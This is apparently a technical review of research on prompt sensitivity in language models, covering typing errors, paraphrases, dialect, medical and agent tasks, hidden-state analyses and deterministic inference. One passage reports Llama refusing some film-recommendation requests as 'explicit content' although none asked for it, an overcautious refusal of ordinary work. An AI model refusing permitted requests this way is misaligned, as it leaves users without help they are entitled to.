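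To test the idea, they reran 100 damaged GSM8K problems while restoring parts of the model's internal processing to what it had been for the clean text:

- Restoring only the attention made Llama 3.1 8B worse, by an amount equal to 41% of the accuracy it had lost.
- Restoring only the vectors that represent the tokens recovered 56% of the loss.
- Restoring both recovered 71%.

Correct attention helps little when the word it points to is damaged. Restoring both the attention and the word also helped Mistral and Gemma, but Qwen3.5 9B did not recover reliably.

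Diversion therefore happens inside these models, but it doesn't explain the errors by itself. Once Zhu and colleagues accounted for damaged numbers, the amount of diverted attention didn't predict which GSM8K answers would become wrong. Splitting words into more tokens isn't always harmful either. Simulated text-scanning errors split more words than letter swaps did, but Llama 3.3 70B scored 91% on GSM8K with scanning errors, 79% with letter swaps and 95% on clean text. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the scanning errors produced token patterns the model had seen before.

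### Film recommendations and dialect

Accuracy can't show whether outputs have changed when a task has many acceptable answers. Lacalamita (2026), in *PARSE*, gave 200 film requests and altered versions of them to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek 7B, asking for ten titles each time. The altered versions had either typing errors or grammatical changes found in some dialects, such as dropping "is" or writing "ain't want no". Repeating each original request ten times gave a baseline for random variation.

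Grammatical changes barely affected the films' average rating on IMDb, a film database. Typing errors had much larger effects on the two open models. Misplaced spaces raised the average rating of Llama's recommendations by 0.63 points, about 26 times the typical variation between identical runs. The films also had about five times as many user votes, and the share of action films rose by 16 percentage points. So Llama defaulted to famous films when the errors made the request harder to process. That could be the opposite of what the user wanted, since one of the requests rejects "over-marketed fluff".

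In Lacalamita's tests of GPT-4o-mini, none of the ratings changed significantly, but misplaced spaces moved the model's choices towards better-known films, with about 16% more votes. Measuring only the ratings would have made the model look robust. Llama returned a readable list for every original request but failed to do so for 71 of the 1,200 requests with typing errors, sometimes because it refused to provide "explicit content", which none of the requests had asked for.

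Lacalamita tested full dialect rewrites on a different task, in which the models rated how acceptable it was to share certain information in education. Prompts in dialects such as African American English and Indian English changed the ratings significantly. Across the altered prompts, ratings tended to become more restrictive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the dialect versions, and Lacalamita warns that such rewrites may be closer to caricature than to real usage.

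### Medical questions

A changed answer matters more when someone may act on it. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives the example of a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original prompt, but after a change in sentence structure it diagnosed pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs), which needs different treatment.

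The study gives little idea of how often this happens. Alkaeed tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 exam questions, and mainly measured how similar their answers were to the reference answers and how many responses were valid. For GPT-3.5, the share of valid responses fell from 99.23% to 96.12% after changes of vocabulary and to 94.20% after changes of structure. These figures don't measure how often the models gave correct diagnoses or harmful advice. Some replacements also changed the meaning, such as "stethoscope" for "auscultation" (listening to the body). Yun and colleagues' comparison of differently framed questions about clinical trials is better evidence on medical advice, because they checked what the answers implied about the treatment.

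### Agents and tools

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a booking database. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that if an agent misreads its instructions, it may carry the mistake into every later step.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The latest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are older than the leading models of December 2026. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, and GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. The score for prompt robustness was

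min(accuracy with paraphrases / accuracy with the original, 1)

so an agent that completed 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the paraphrased ones would score 0.9.

Most agents coped well when a tool failed or a data format changed, but some handled paraphrased prompts much better than others. The latest models generally showed modest improvements. Because the robustness score compares averages, it doesn't reflect gains and losses that cancel out. The agents were also inconsistent when they repeated identical tasks, so some of the measured difference may be random.

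The wording of a tool's description affects whether a model uses the tool at all. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports how often three open models called a tool on graph problems under three versions of its description:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 96% | 92% |
| Phi-4 | 45% | 92% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 87% | 87% |

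The task instructions mattered too, sometimes because of a single clause. For Qwen2.5 72B, the rate of tool calls on graph problems differed by 99 percentage points between the versions of the instructions that produced the most and fewest calls. The gap disappeared when every version ended with the same sentence instead of its own clause about the output format. But for Qwen3 8B, the same change increased the gap from 10 points to 21. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found small edits to tool descriptions can also change which tool a model prefers.

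### Comparing the results

Scoring makes it hard to compare the sizes of these effects. Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.75% on unaltered GSM8K problems in Brittlebench but 95% on a sample of 100 in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The difference is too large to come from the choice of problems, so Brittlebench's prompt or scoring program probably lowered the model's score considerably even before the wording was altered. Hua and colleagues have this kind of error in mind when they argue that much reported sensitivity is an artifact of evaluation. But it can't explain all of the sensitivity, because typing errors also reduced accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' tests, where the same model scored 95% without them.

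The effect of a prompt change depends on the combination of change and task. Typing errors do the most harm when the answer depends on a few exact words or numbers, as in arithmetic. Paraphrases lower most models' scores only slightly on multiple-choice questions, but they still cause trouble for some agents, which have to work out what to do from the instructions. Small grammatical changes had little effect on film ratings, but deleting function words in Brittlebench lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.56 points and GPT-5's by 8.34.

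Larger models are somewhat less sensitive. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the 70B model lost 7.08 points to word-level changes, compared with 9.42 for the 8B model, and it lost half as much to padding. With wrong-key errors in 10% of the words, Llama 3.3 70B lost only about a point on GSM8K in one sample of 100 problems and five points in another, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 18. Rabanser and colleagues also found that robustness generally improves with size. There are exceptions, such as Qwen3 8B, which lost more than twice as much to padding as Qwen3 4B. Claude Opus 4.5 still lost more than six points to extra spaces.

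Reasoning before answering usually makes models more accurate, but the evidence that it makes them less sensitive to prompt changes is weak. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning on prompts altered with three of the most damaging word-level changes. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 92.00% to 89.21%, a loss of 2.79 points. With reasoning, it fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a loss of 2.38 points, which is about 15% smaller. GPT-5 also rated the reasoning slightly lower in quality when the prompts were altered.

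Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-5.4. Wrong-key errors lowered its score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 with high reasoning, and they conclude that reasoning increases the loss. The samples are too small to settle this. If the four scores were independent, the 5.4-point difference would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Comparing the two modes question by question would give a more precise estimate, but they report no confidence intervals for these results.

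GPT-4o's results on GSM8K show another difficulty with such comparisons. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 42% to 90% on clean problems and from 40% to 70% on problems with swapped letters. The loss from swapped letters grew from 2 points to 20, which makes the model look more sensitive. But a user who makes typing errors would still get more correct answers by asking for step-by-step reasoning.

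## Why a small prompt change can alter the answer

A language model computes its answer from the exact wording of the prompt, with no separate step that extracts the meaning and discards the wording. Almost any edit therefore changes the numbers inside the model. Most of these changes don't alter the answer, because they don't shift the numbers far enough, or in the right direction, to make a different answer the most likely one.

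Random variation is too small to explain all the changed answers. Faghih and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, repeated runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases, while different wordings differed in up to 16.4%.

### From a changed word to a changed answer

Suppose the owner of the ticket sorter replaces "analyze" with "examine" in the template. The edit passes through the model in five steps:

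1. *Tokens.* Software splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. "Examine" has different numbers from "analyze".
2. *Hidden states.* The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, using information from the tokens before it. Tokens before the edit keep their old hidden states, but those after it can change, including the last token in the prompt.
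3. *Scores.* The scores of the possible next tokens depend on the last token's final hidden state, so they change too.
4. *First token.* Under greedy decoding, the answer begins differently if the edit has put a new token on top.
5. *Continuation.* The model builds the rest of the answer on this token, so an early difference can affect everything that follows.

For a one-word label, the fourth step usually determines the answer. In longer replies, the fifth step can turn a small difference into a large one. *The Wording Effect* (2026) describes a maths problem whose answer is 188 mm. When the researchers reorganised its sentences, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information. A reply that begins that way is unlikely to go on to do the calculation.

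The answer margin is the top answer's score minus the next highest score. If "Order" scores 2.1 and "Support" scores 2.0, the margin is 0.1, and a prompt edit that shifts the difference by 0.2 towards "Support" reverses the answer. If the scores are 5.0 and 2.0, the same shift leaves "Order" ahead by 2.8. Counting only these two tokens, the shift lowers the probability of "Order" from 52.5% to 47.5% when the margin is small and from 95.3% to 94.3% when it is large. An edit that raises both scores equally does not change the margin.

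### Distance between equivalent prompts

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* connects hidden states to outputs with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near one point. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts at the same layer, and let P(y | h) be the probability of the next token y. Then

ln P(y | h₁) − ln P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

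The gradient g lists how fast ln P changes as each number in h₀ increases. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The size of such a product can never exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|g · (h₁ − h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The right-hand side is the study's upper bound on prompt sensitivity. It is small if the two prompts produce nearly the same hidden state or if the output barely depends on that state.

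A large bound allows a large change in the output but doesn't make one likely, because the effect also depends on the direction of the prompt change. Suppose g is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. A change of (0.6, −0.8) has length 1 and raises ln P by 0.5, exactly the bound. A change of (4, 3) is five times as long, so its bound is 2.5, but its effect on ln P is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

The researchers calculated the bound for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but not fast enough to stop the bound from rising. For comparison, the researchers trained ResNet, an image classifier, and found that pictures of the same kind of object mostly moved closer together until its final stage. They conclude that language models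 disperse equivalent prompts instead of clustering them, and so have to learn each wording separately. (Conflicting updates from different wordings during training may add to the problem.)

The comparison with ResNet is weak. The researchers scaled ResNet's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances, so only their directions counted. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so a distance of 70 means they did not scale the language model's vectors. Hidden states often get longer from layer to layer, which increases distances even if the directions converge. For example, two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60° are 1 apart, but if they grow to length 70 and the angle narrows to 30°, they are about 36 apart. To show dispersion, the researchers would need to compare directions and check whether prompts with different meanings are further apart than equivalent ones.

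Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PromptSensiScore, which measures how often two variants of a prompt produce different answers. This evidence is weak because each family contained only two or three models, and it shows only a correlation.

The researchers also ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from an equivalent prompt, and let the remaining layers continue. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in ln P between equivalent prompts was 2.49, a twelvefold difference in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 at the halfway point, and to 0.73 at three-quarters. The difference fell in all 11 models.

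This shows that the hidden state carries much of the wording's effect to the output. But overwriting a vector removes every difference in it, including differences of direction, so the result does not show that distance in particular matters. Later edits were also bound to look more effective, since copying the last hidden state before the output would make the two outputs identical.

The first-order approximation can fail for several reasons:

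- *Long distances.* A straight line fits a curve well only near the starting point. The approximation leaves out a remainder that can grow with the square of the distance, so the true change can exceed the "upper bound".
- *Other tokens.* The later layers also use the hidden states of earlier tokens in the prompt, which differ between the two prompts as well. An expansion around one token's state ignores them.
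- *The wrong output.* The study mainly tracks the probability of the correct option's letter, not its lead over the other options. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others end with the last option. After a template without that cue, the model may be more likely to begin with a word such as "The", which lowers the probability of every letter without changing their order.

A shift shared by all the answer letters may also explain why, in all but two of the study's models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. A template can move all the options' scores up or down together without changing the answer.

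### Where typing errors act

The same study measured how far different kinds of edit moved the hidden states. In most models and datasets, typing errors moved them further than stray spaces, capitals and punctuation did, and those moved them further than replacing one to three words with equivalents. This fits the finding that typing errors usually lower accuracy more than paraphrases do, although this comparison did not measure wrong answers.

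In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed damaged text through GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, two families of small, older models. They took 300 Wikipedia passages and replaced characters with random ones or with neighbouring keys, as in typing errors, or replaced or shuffled whole tokens and words. In GPT-2, they compared the hidden states for the clean and damaged text at every layer, using a similarity score that ignores rotations and changes of scale. Similarity was lowest for random characters and typing errors, and stayed fairly high for shuffled tokens.

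At higher error rates, both kinds of character damage also reduced the estimated dimension of GPT-2's hidden states in the early layers. This dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the states vary. The drop suggests that damaged spelling affects the model early, when it is still combining pieces of words. But the dimension increased more in Qwen2.5's early layers than in GPT-2's, so the pattern may not be general.

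These measurements can't locate the damage precisely. An error that splits one token into three shifts every later token by two positions, so the similarity score compares the hidden states of different words. Some of the low similarity therefore comes from misalignment. Error rates also aren't comparable between types of error. If 5% of characters are wrong, about 23% of five-letter words contain an error, whereas a 5% word-replacement rate affects only 5% of words.

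Chan and colleagues restored the clean output of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) at a time and measured how much of the model's normal behaviour returned. They did this only for texts with replaced or shuffled tokens, because the method requires the clean and damaged texts to have the same number of tokens. Restoring a head tended to help more if the head was good at copying the tokens it attended to. For typing errors, they described the effects without intervening, so the earlier experiments on how misspelled words divert attention remain better evidence of how those errors cause wrong answers.

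### Predicting which answers will change

If the answer margin matters, it should help predict which answers will stay the same after a rewrite. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, using 500 MMLU questions with six rewrites each. Each of the six made a different kind of change, such as adding irrelevant information or turning a statement into the form "It was the parcel that arrived late". Qwen3 32B answered 193 of 2,394 rewrites (8.1%) incorrectly and Gemma 4 31B answered 185 of 2,568 (7.2%) incorrectly, counting only questions that each model had answered correctly in their original form.

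Hu and colleagues predicted these failures from three quantities:

- *Clean margin (M).* The score of the correct option minus that of the best wrong option, on the original question.
- *Displacement (D).* The distance between the last prompt token's hidden states for the original and the rewrite. In Qwen, they measured it at layer 52 of 64.
- *Local gain (G).* The distance a few layers later divided by the displacement. If the distance is 10 at layer 52 and 13 at layer 54, the gain is 1.3.

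After putting the three on a common scale, they fitted the formula

probability of failure = 1 / (1 + e^(−[β₀ + β₁M + β₂D + β₃G]))

A larger margin lowered the predicted risk, and a larger displacement or gain raised it. The formula was fitted to five families of rewrites and tested on the sixth, using different questions, to check that it didn't depend on one kind of rewrite. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give 0.5.

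| Model | Clean margin alone | Margin, displacement and gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.787 | 0.910 |

The margin is therefore a good predictor by itself, even though it doesn't use the rewritten prompt. The internal measures add information about which rewrite will fail. When Hu and colleagues paired failed and successful rewrites of the same question in Qwen, the failed rewrite had the larger displacement in 68% of pairs and the larger gain in 78%.

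An AI-assisted check accepted only 261 of 600 rewrites as clearly preserving the task. The formula worked about equally well on accepted and rejected rewrites, so changes of meaning probably don't explain its success. A more serious problem is that Hu and colleagues chose the layers after seeing the results on the same questions. When they applied the fixed formula to ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions, Qwen's AUROC was 0.926, lower than the 0.956 for margin alone. The formula also predicted a failure rate of 10%, four times the actual rate of 2.5%. With only 15 failures among 604 rewrites, neither AUROC is precise.

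Hu and colleagues also tested a first-order approximation that used gradients from halfway through Qwen to estimate how much each rewrite would reduce the margin. Its AUROC was only 0.683, and it almost never predicted that a wrong option would overtake the correct one. The approximation worked better near the output. At layer 54, its estimate of the effect of replacing one hidden state was off by an average of 0.18 score points, compared with an average effect of 0.90. But replacing that state did not reproduce the effect of the whole rewrite, which averaged 1.15 points. The two effects differed by 0.39 points on average, and a better approximation of the replacement could not remove that difference.

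### Why a large internal change can be harmless

Displacement and gain measure only the size of a change, but its effect also depends on its direction. In the two-number example, the longer change had no effect because it was at right angles to the gradient. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that two rewrites can have the same displacement and gain but push the answer in opposite directions.

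A further experiment in Qwen tested whether the direction of a change in the hidden state affects the answer. For 187 rewrites that had caused wrong answers, replacing the last token's hidden state at layer 54 with the one from the original question corrected 81% of the answers, and moving it only halfway corrected 51%. In a test on 72 of these failures, moving halfway towards the original state again corrected 51%, while equally large moves in random directions corrected only 3%.

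A stricter experiment held the displacement and gain constant and changed only the direction of part of the difference. The new direction came from another rewrite of the same question:

| Edit | Borrowed direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected, using a direction from a successful rewrite | 75% | about 39% |
| Correct answers made wrong, using a direction from a failed rewrite | 34% | about 1% |

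The random directions probably corrected many answers because they removed the harmful direction. The borrowed directions still had much larger effects, which shows that direction can change the answer when size stays the same. The experiment covered 44 questions that each had both failed and successful rewrites, so these percentages don't apply to questions in general.

There was no sign of a single harmful direction that a developer could remove. Each correction relied on hidden states from the same question. In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues put the four options of each ReClor question in four different orders. They looked only at questions that Qwen answered correctly in every order before the rewrite. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four. The failures came from particular combinations of wording and option order, so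 banning a wording after one failure might achieve little.

The evidence from interventions is weaker for Gemma. Replacing the last token's hidden state at layer 38 of 60 corrected only 4 of 24 wrong answers. That edit came earlier in the network than the one in Qwen, and the later layers could still use information from the other tokens of the rewritten prompt.

### Interactions between words

Researchers can also describe internal changes by the combinations of words that support an answer. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* defines an interaction as the extra effect a group of words has when all of them are present. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, a meaning neither word has alone.

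To measure an interaction, the researchers mask words and record v = ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the correct answer. For two words,

I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

Suppose v is −2.0 with neither word, −1.8 with "green", −1.5 with "hand" and 1.0 with both. Separately, the words add 0.2 and 0.5. Together they add 3.0, so the interaction is 2.3. For a larger group S, the formula adds and subtracts the scores of all its subsets S′:

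I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′)

where |S| is the number of words in S. The interactions always add up to the model's score, apart from a constant for the fully masked text. This is true of any function, so it doesn't prove that the model works by combining words in this way. Better support comes from the finding that the strongest 3–5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the score closely.

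The study's sensitivity measure, Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS), compares the interactions within a question and its options under two templates. For each interaction that is strong under at least one template, it calculates

|I − I′| / [(|I| + |I′|)/2]

and averages the results over interactions, pairs of templates and questions. The value is 0 if an interaction stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. In one example, a model had to pick the animal that does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" switched its choice from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only slipped from 0.62 to 0.61, which adds 0.03 to the average. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, which adds 2.

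Across 50 open models and five templates that differed only in capitals and separators, IPS ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral 7B. Models with lower IPS tended to give the same answer more often. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the strong interactions changed substantially. The researchers interpret this as hidden instability, but it may often be harmless because the answer depends on the sum of the interactions, and opposite changes can cancel out.

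Four factors went with lower IPS:

- *Instruction tuning.* Llama 3 8B scored 1.655 before it and 1.473 after it. Almost all the other pairs showed a decrease too.
- *Size.* The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models improved at every step, from 1.684 with 0.5 billion parameters to 1.268 with 72 billion.
- *Dense architecture.* A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of them. Qwen3 4B Instruct, which is dense, scored 1.484. A mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model that uses 3 billion parameters at a time scored 1.580. The Mistral family was an exception, since its dense base model had the higher score.
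- *Few-shot examples.* Adding one example to the prompt usually produced the largest drop, and further examples helped less.

The researchers suggest that changing the template may send the same question to different experts, but they didn't test this by controlling the routing.

Results for the distance between hidden states were less consistent. Instruction tuning reduced the distance between equivalent prompts in nine of 15 pairs of models and increased it in six. The researchers take this as evidence that distance is a poor measure of sensitivity. The distances may also not be comparable, because training can change the length of the vectors.

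All four factors had their largest effect on interactions among few words, which the study defines as up to a third of the words in the question and options. These interactions were already the most stable. Interactions among more than two-thirds of the words were the least stable and improved very little. A model could therefore become more robust overall and still be unreliable on questions that depend on many words at once, though the study didn't test whether such questions produce more changed answers.

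The evidence for the four factors differs in kind. Adding few-shot examples is an intervention on the prompt, because the model stays the same. Comparisons before and after instruction tuning show the effect of the whole training process, not of any one part. Comparisons of size and architecture are correlational, because the models can also differ in other ways. The link between robustness and interactions among small numbers of words is also correlational, because the researchers didn't stabilise particular interactions inside a model and check whether its answers became more consistent.

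## What deterministic representations would and would not fix

The case for "deterministic representations" as a remedy for prompt sensitivity is that if two equivalent prompts produced the same representation inside a model, they would also get the same answer. Let h(x) be everything the model retains from prompt x when it starts to write, and let g be the rule that turns h(x) into an answer. If h(x) = h(x′), then g(h(x)) = g(h(x′)).

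The argument is valid as long as g is deterministic and h(x) includes everything the model uses from the prompt. The last token's final hidden state is not enough, because the model also uses the hidden states of earlier prompt tokens when it writes the rest of the answer.

The phrase "deterministic representations" has no settled meaning. Amazon Science's call for proposals lists human feedback, new datasets and distillation among its topics of interest, but it doesn't mention deterministic representations. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, use "deterministic hidden-state embeddings" in a narrower sense. They found that a model's vectors for a given input became stable across runs when they froze its parameters, switched off its random components and fixed the random seed. Their finding concerns repeated prompts rather than reworded ones. Bakshi (2025), in *The Term "Non-Deterministic"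 and LLMs*, describes a related confusion in which people call models non-deterministic when they mean that it is hard to know which prompt will produce the output they want.

At least three different properties could go by the name:

| Property | Definition | Do equivalent prompts get the same answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run determinism | The model gives the same output f(x) each time it receives the identical prompt x | Not necessarily |
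| Canonical form | A converter c turns equivalent prompts into one standard text, so that c(x) = c(x′), and the model sees only that text | Yes, if the model is also deterministic |
| Invariant hidden states | h(x) and h(x′) are equal, or at most a small distance ε apart, while prompts that need different answers stay further apart | Yes if they are equal and decoding is deterministic; if they are only close, it depends on the answer margin |

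### A repeatable answer can still depend on the wording

A model that is deterministic from run to run always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but it can still give different answers to two equivalent prompts, x and x′. Suppose a customer's message fits labels A and B almost equally well. With x, the model gives A a probability of 0.51 and B 0.49. With x′, the probabilities are reversed. The table shows how often two answers match under three ways of choosing the label.

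| Method | x submitted twice | x and x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 0.51² + 0.49² = 50.02% | 2 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 49.98% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling with one shared random number | 100% | 98% |

Greedy decoding always returns A for wording x and B for wording x′. This removes all disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, but the answers to the two wordings now never match, whereas they matched about half the time before.

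In the last row, the software draws one number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number is below A's probability. If both prompts use the same number, their labels differ only when it falls between 0.49 and 0.51. Fixing that number in advance makes the system as repeatable as greedy decoding, yet the two prompts would get the same label for 98% of possible numbers. So repeatability alone does not determine how often equivalent prompts agree. None of the methods improves accuracy. If A is the correct label, each is right half the time on average across the two prompts.

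Greedy decoding helps when the most likely answer is the same under both wordings. If answer A to a two-choice question had a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under the other, independently sampled answers would match 58% of the time, while greedy answers would always match.

In tests, real models remained sensitive to phrasing even without sampling. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases. The settings were deterministic, and the models could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most stable answers, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to phrasing. Hu and colleagues also read answers directly from the models' scores, so sampling can't explain the wrong answers that their rewrites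 caused.

For free text, *Geometric and Topological Structure of LLM Responses under Prompt Variations* (Symonov, Palagin and Symonov, 2026) calls a model stable if the embeddings of its answers to equivalent queries lie within a distance ε of each other. With the temperature near zero, the average distance between answers was 0.01–0.02 when a query was repeated. When it was reworded, the average was 0.03 for factual queries, 0.13 for logical ones and 0.12 for instructions. The pattern fits the other results, but the reported standard deviations suggest that each figure comes from only two queries.

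### Why identical prompts differ at temperature zero

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding should make them repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traced this to the combination of rounding and server traffic.

Computers store most of the numbers inside a model with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first and then added the 8 to 1,000, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010.

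He found that the operations a model uses to generate text don't add numbers in the order in which a graphics chip's cores finish. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result every time. These findings contradict the common explanation that results vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in a different order each time.

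The order of addition changes because servers process several users' requests in one batch. Each core can calculate whole sums when the batch is large, but when it is small, the software may split each sum among several cores to keep them all busy, then add up the parts. The number of other people using the service therefore affects the rounding in a user's request. The server would repeat its results if it received the same set of requests, but each user controls only their own.

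He fixed this by rewriting the three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In attention, for example, the new version splits the list into pieces of a fixed size, rather than into a number of pieces that depends on the load.

To measure the effect, Horace He submitted the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. The standard software produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so a match rule that compared facts would not count this first difference. With the repaired operations, all 1,000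 texts were identical.

Making outputs repeatable slows generation. On a smaller Qwen3 model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds, about 60% longer, with the better of two repaired versions. Little effort had gone into optimising the repaired code. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode, built on the same repair, for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

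A developer who runs a model privately may never see the problem. Bakshi ran one prompt through a small model 100 times without sampling and got the same text each time. Each run processed only that prompt, so the batch size never changed.

### Replay, audit and measurement

A repeatable model lets the owner of the ticket sorter reproduce a mistake. If a customer complains about a misfiled message, the owner can submit the logged prompt again, see the same wrong label and test a correction. An auditor can rerun a sample of old requests to check that the logged labels came from the stated model and template.

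Measurement also becomes simpler. In the earlier comparison, switching templates changed 18 of 200 outcomes, and the owner had to run the old template a second time to see how many outcomes changed without a switch. With a repeatable model that number is zero, so the new template caused all 18 changes. The owner still needs a significance test to judge whether the new template would do better or worse on future messages, because the 200 messages are only a sample.

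One deterministic run can make a small effect look large. In the example with labels A and B, a shift of two percentage points in probability reverses the answer. A shift from 0.99 to 0.01 would look the same in a log that contains only labels. Logging the probabilities as well, where the provider supplies them, makes it possible to distinguish near ties from large shifts.

Replay also depends on keeping the rest of the system fixed. He's repair makes results independent of the batch size, but a different chip or software version can still change them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips can noticeably alter a model's responses even with greedy decoding. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows. FINOS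 adds that many hosted models receive a hidden system prompt, which the provider may change without telling users. A log that omits the hardware, software version or system prompt may not be enough to reproduce an old answer.

### Converting requests to a canonical form

A canonical form deals with rewording directly. The converter c turns each prompt into a standard text, and the model answers from that text alone, so the whole system gives F(x) = f(c(x)). If c(x) = c(x′), then

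F(x) = f(c(x)) = f(c(x′)) = F(x′).

The proof needs no assumption about how robust the model is, but it has two conditions. The model must not receive the original wording, even as context, because that would reintroduce the difference between the prompts. The model must also be deterministic. If it samples, the two prompts produce the same output probabilities, but in the example above their answers would still match only about half the time.

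Simple rules can serve as the converter for mechanical changes. A rule that replaces every run of spaces with a single space gives the same text for all versions of a message that differ only in the number of spaces between words. In Brittlebench, extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by more than six points, and this rule would remove them before the text reached the model.

No simple rule can recognise that "Where is my parcel?" and "Can you find out what's happened to my parcel?" make the same request. A language model could convert both to a standard sentence, but the converter may itself be sensitive to wording. It might turn one message into "Customer asks for delivery status" and the other into "Customer reports missing parcel". The guarantee then no longer applies, and the sorter may even become less consistent. Suppose two wordings get the same label 92% of the time without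 a converter. With a converter, they get the same standard text half the time, and when the texts differ, the labels match 80% of the time. Overall agreement falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%.

The owner could make matches more likely by allowing the converter only a few fields, such as the product, the problem and the request, each with a short list of values. The simplest form would have one field, with the ticket sorter's three labels as its values. The converter would then be choosing the label, which is the sorter's whole job, and could have the same sensitivity.

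Converters can also merge requests that need different answers. If c(x) = c(y) for two such requests, F must get at least one wrong, however good the model is. Lowercasing, for instance, produces the same text from "Do you have Polish instructions?" and "Do you have polish instructions?", although one customer wants a translation and the other wants to know how to polish the product. A spelling corrector could do more harm by changing "unsafe" to "safe" in a drug leaflet. A test of a converter should therefore also include pairs that need different answers.

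### Hidden states are never exactly equal

The strictest version of the proposal would have the model itself produce identical hidden states for equivalent prompts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that ordinary models essentially never do this. Their theorem covers standard text-generating transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. In outline:

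1. Take any two different prompts, and treat the distance between their last hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. A transformer consists of smooth mathematical operations, so the squared distance is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
2. It is not zero for all parameters. For any two prompts, a person could choose parameters that make the last token attend to the place where the prompts differ, and this separates the hidden states.
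3. Training starts from random parameters, which have zero probability of landing on a set with no volume. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible parameters, but it can't flatten the region onto such a set. The trained model therefore also gives the two prompts different hidden states, with probability one.

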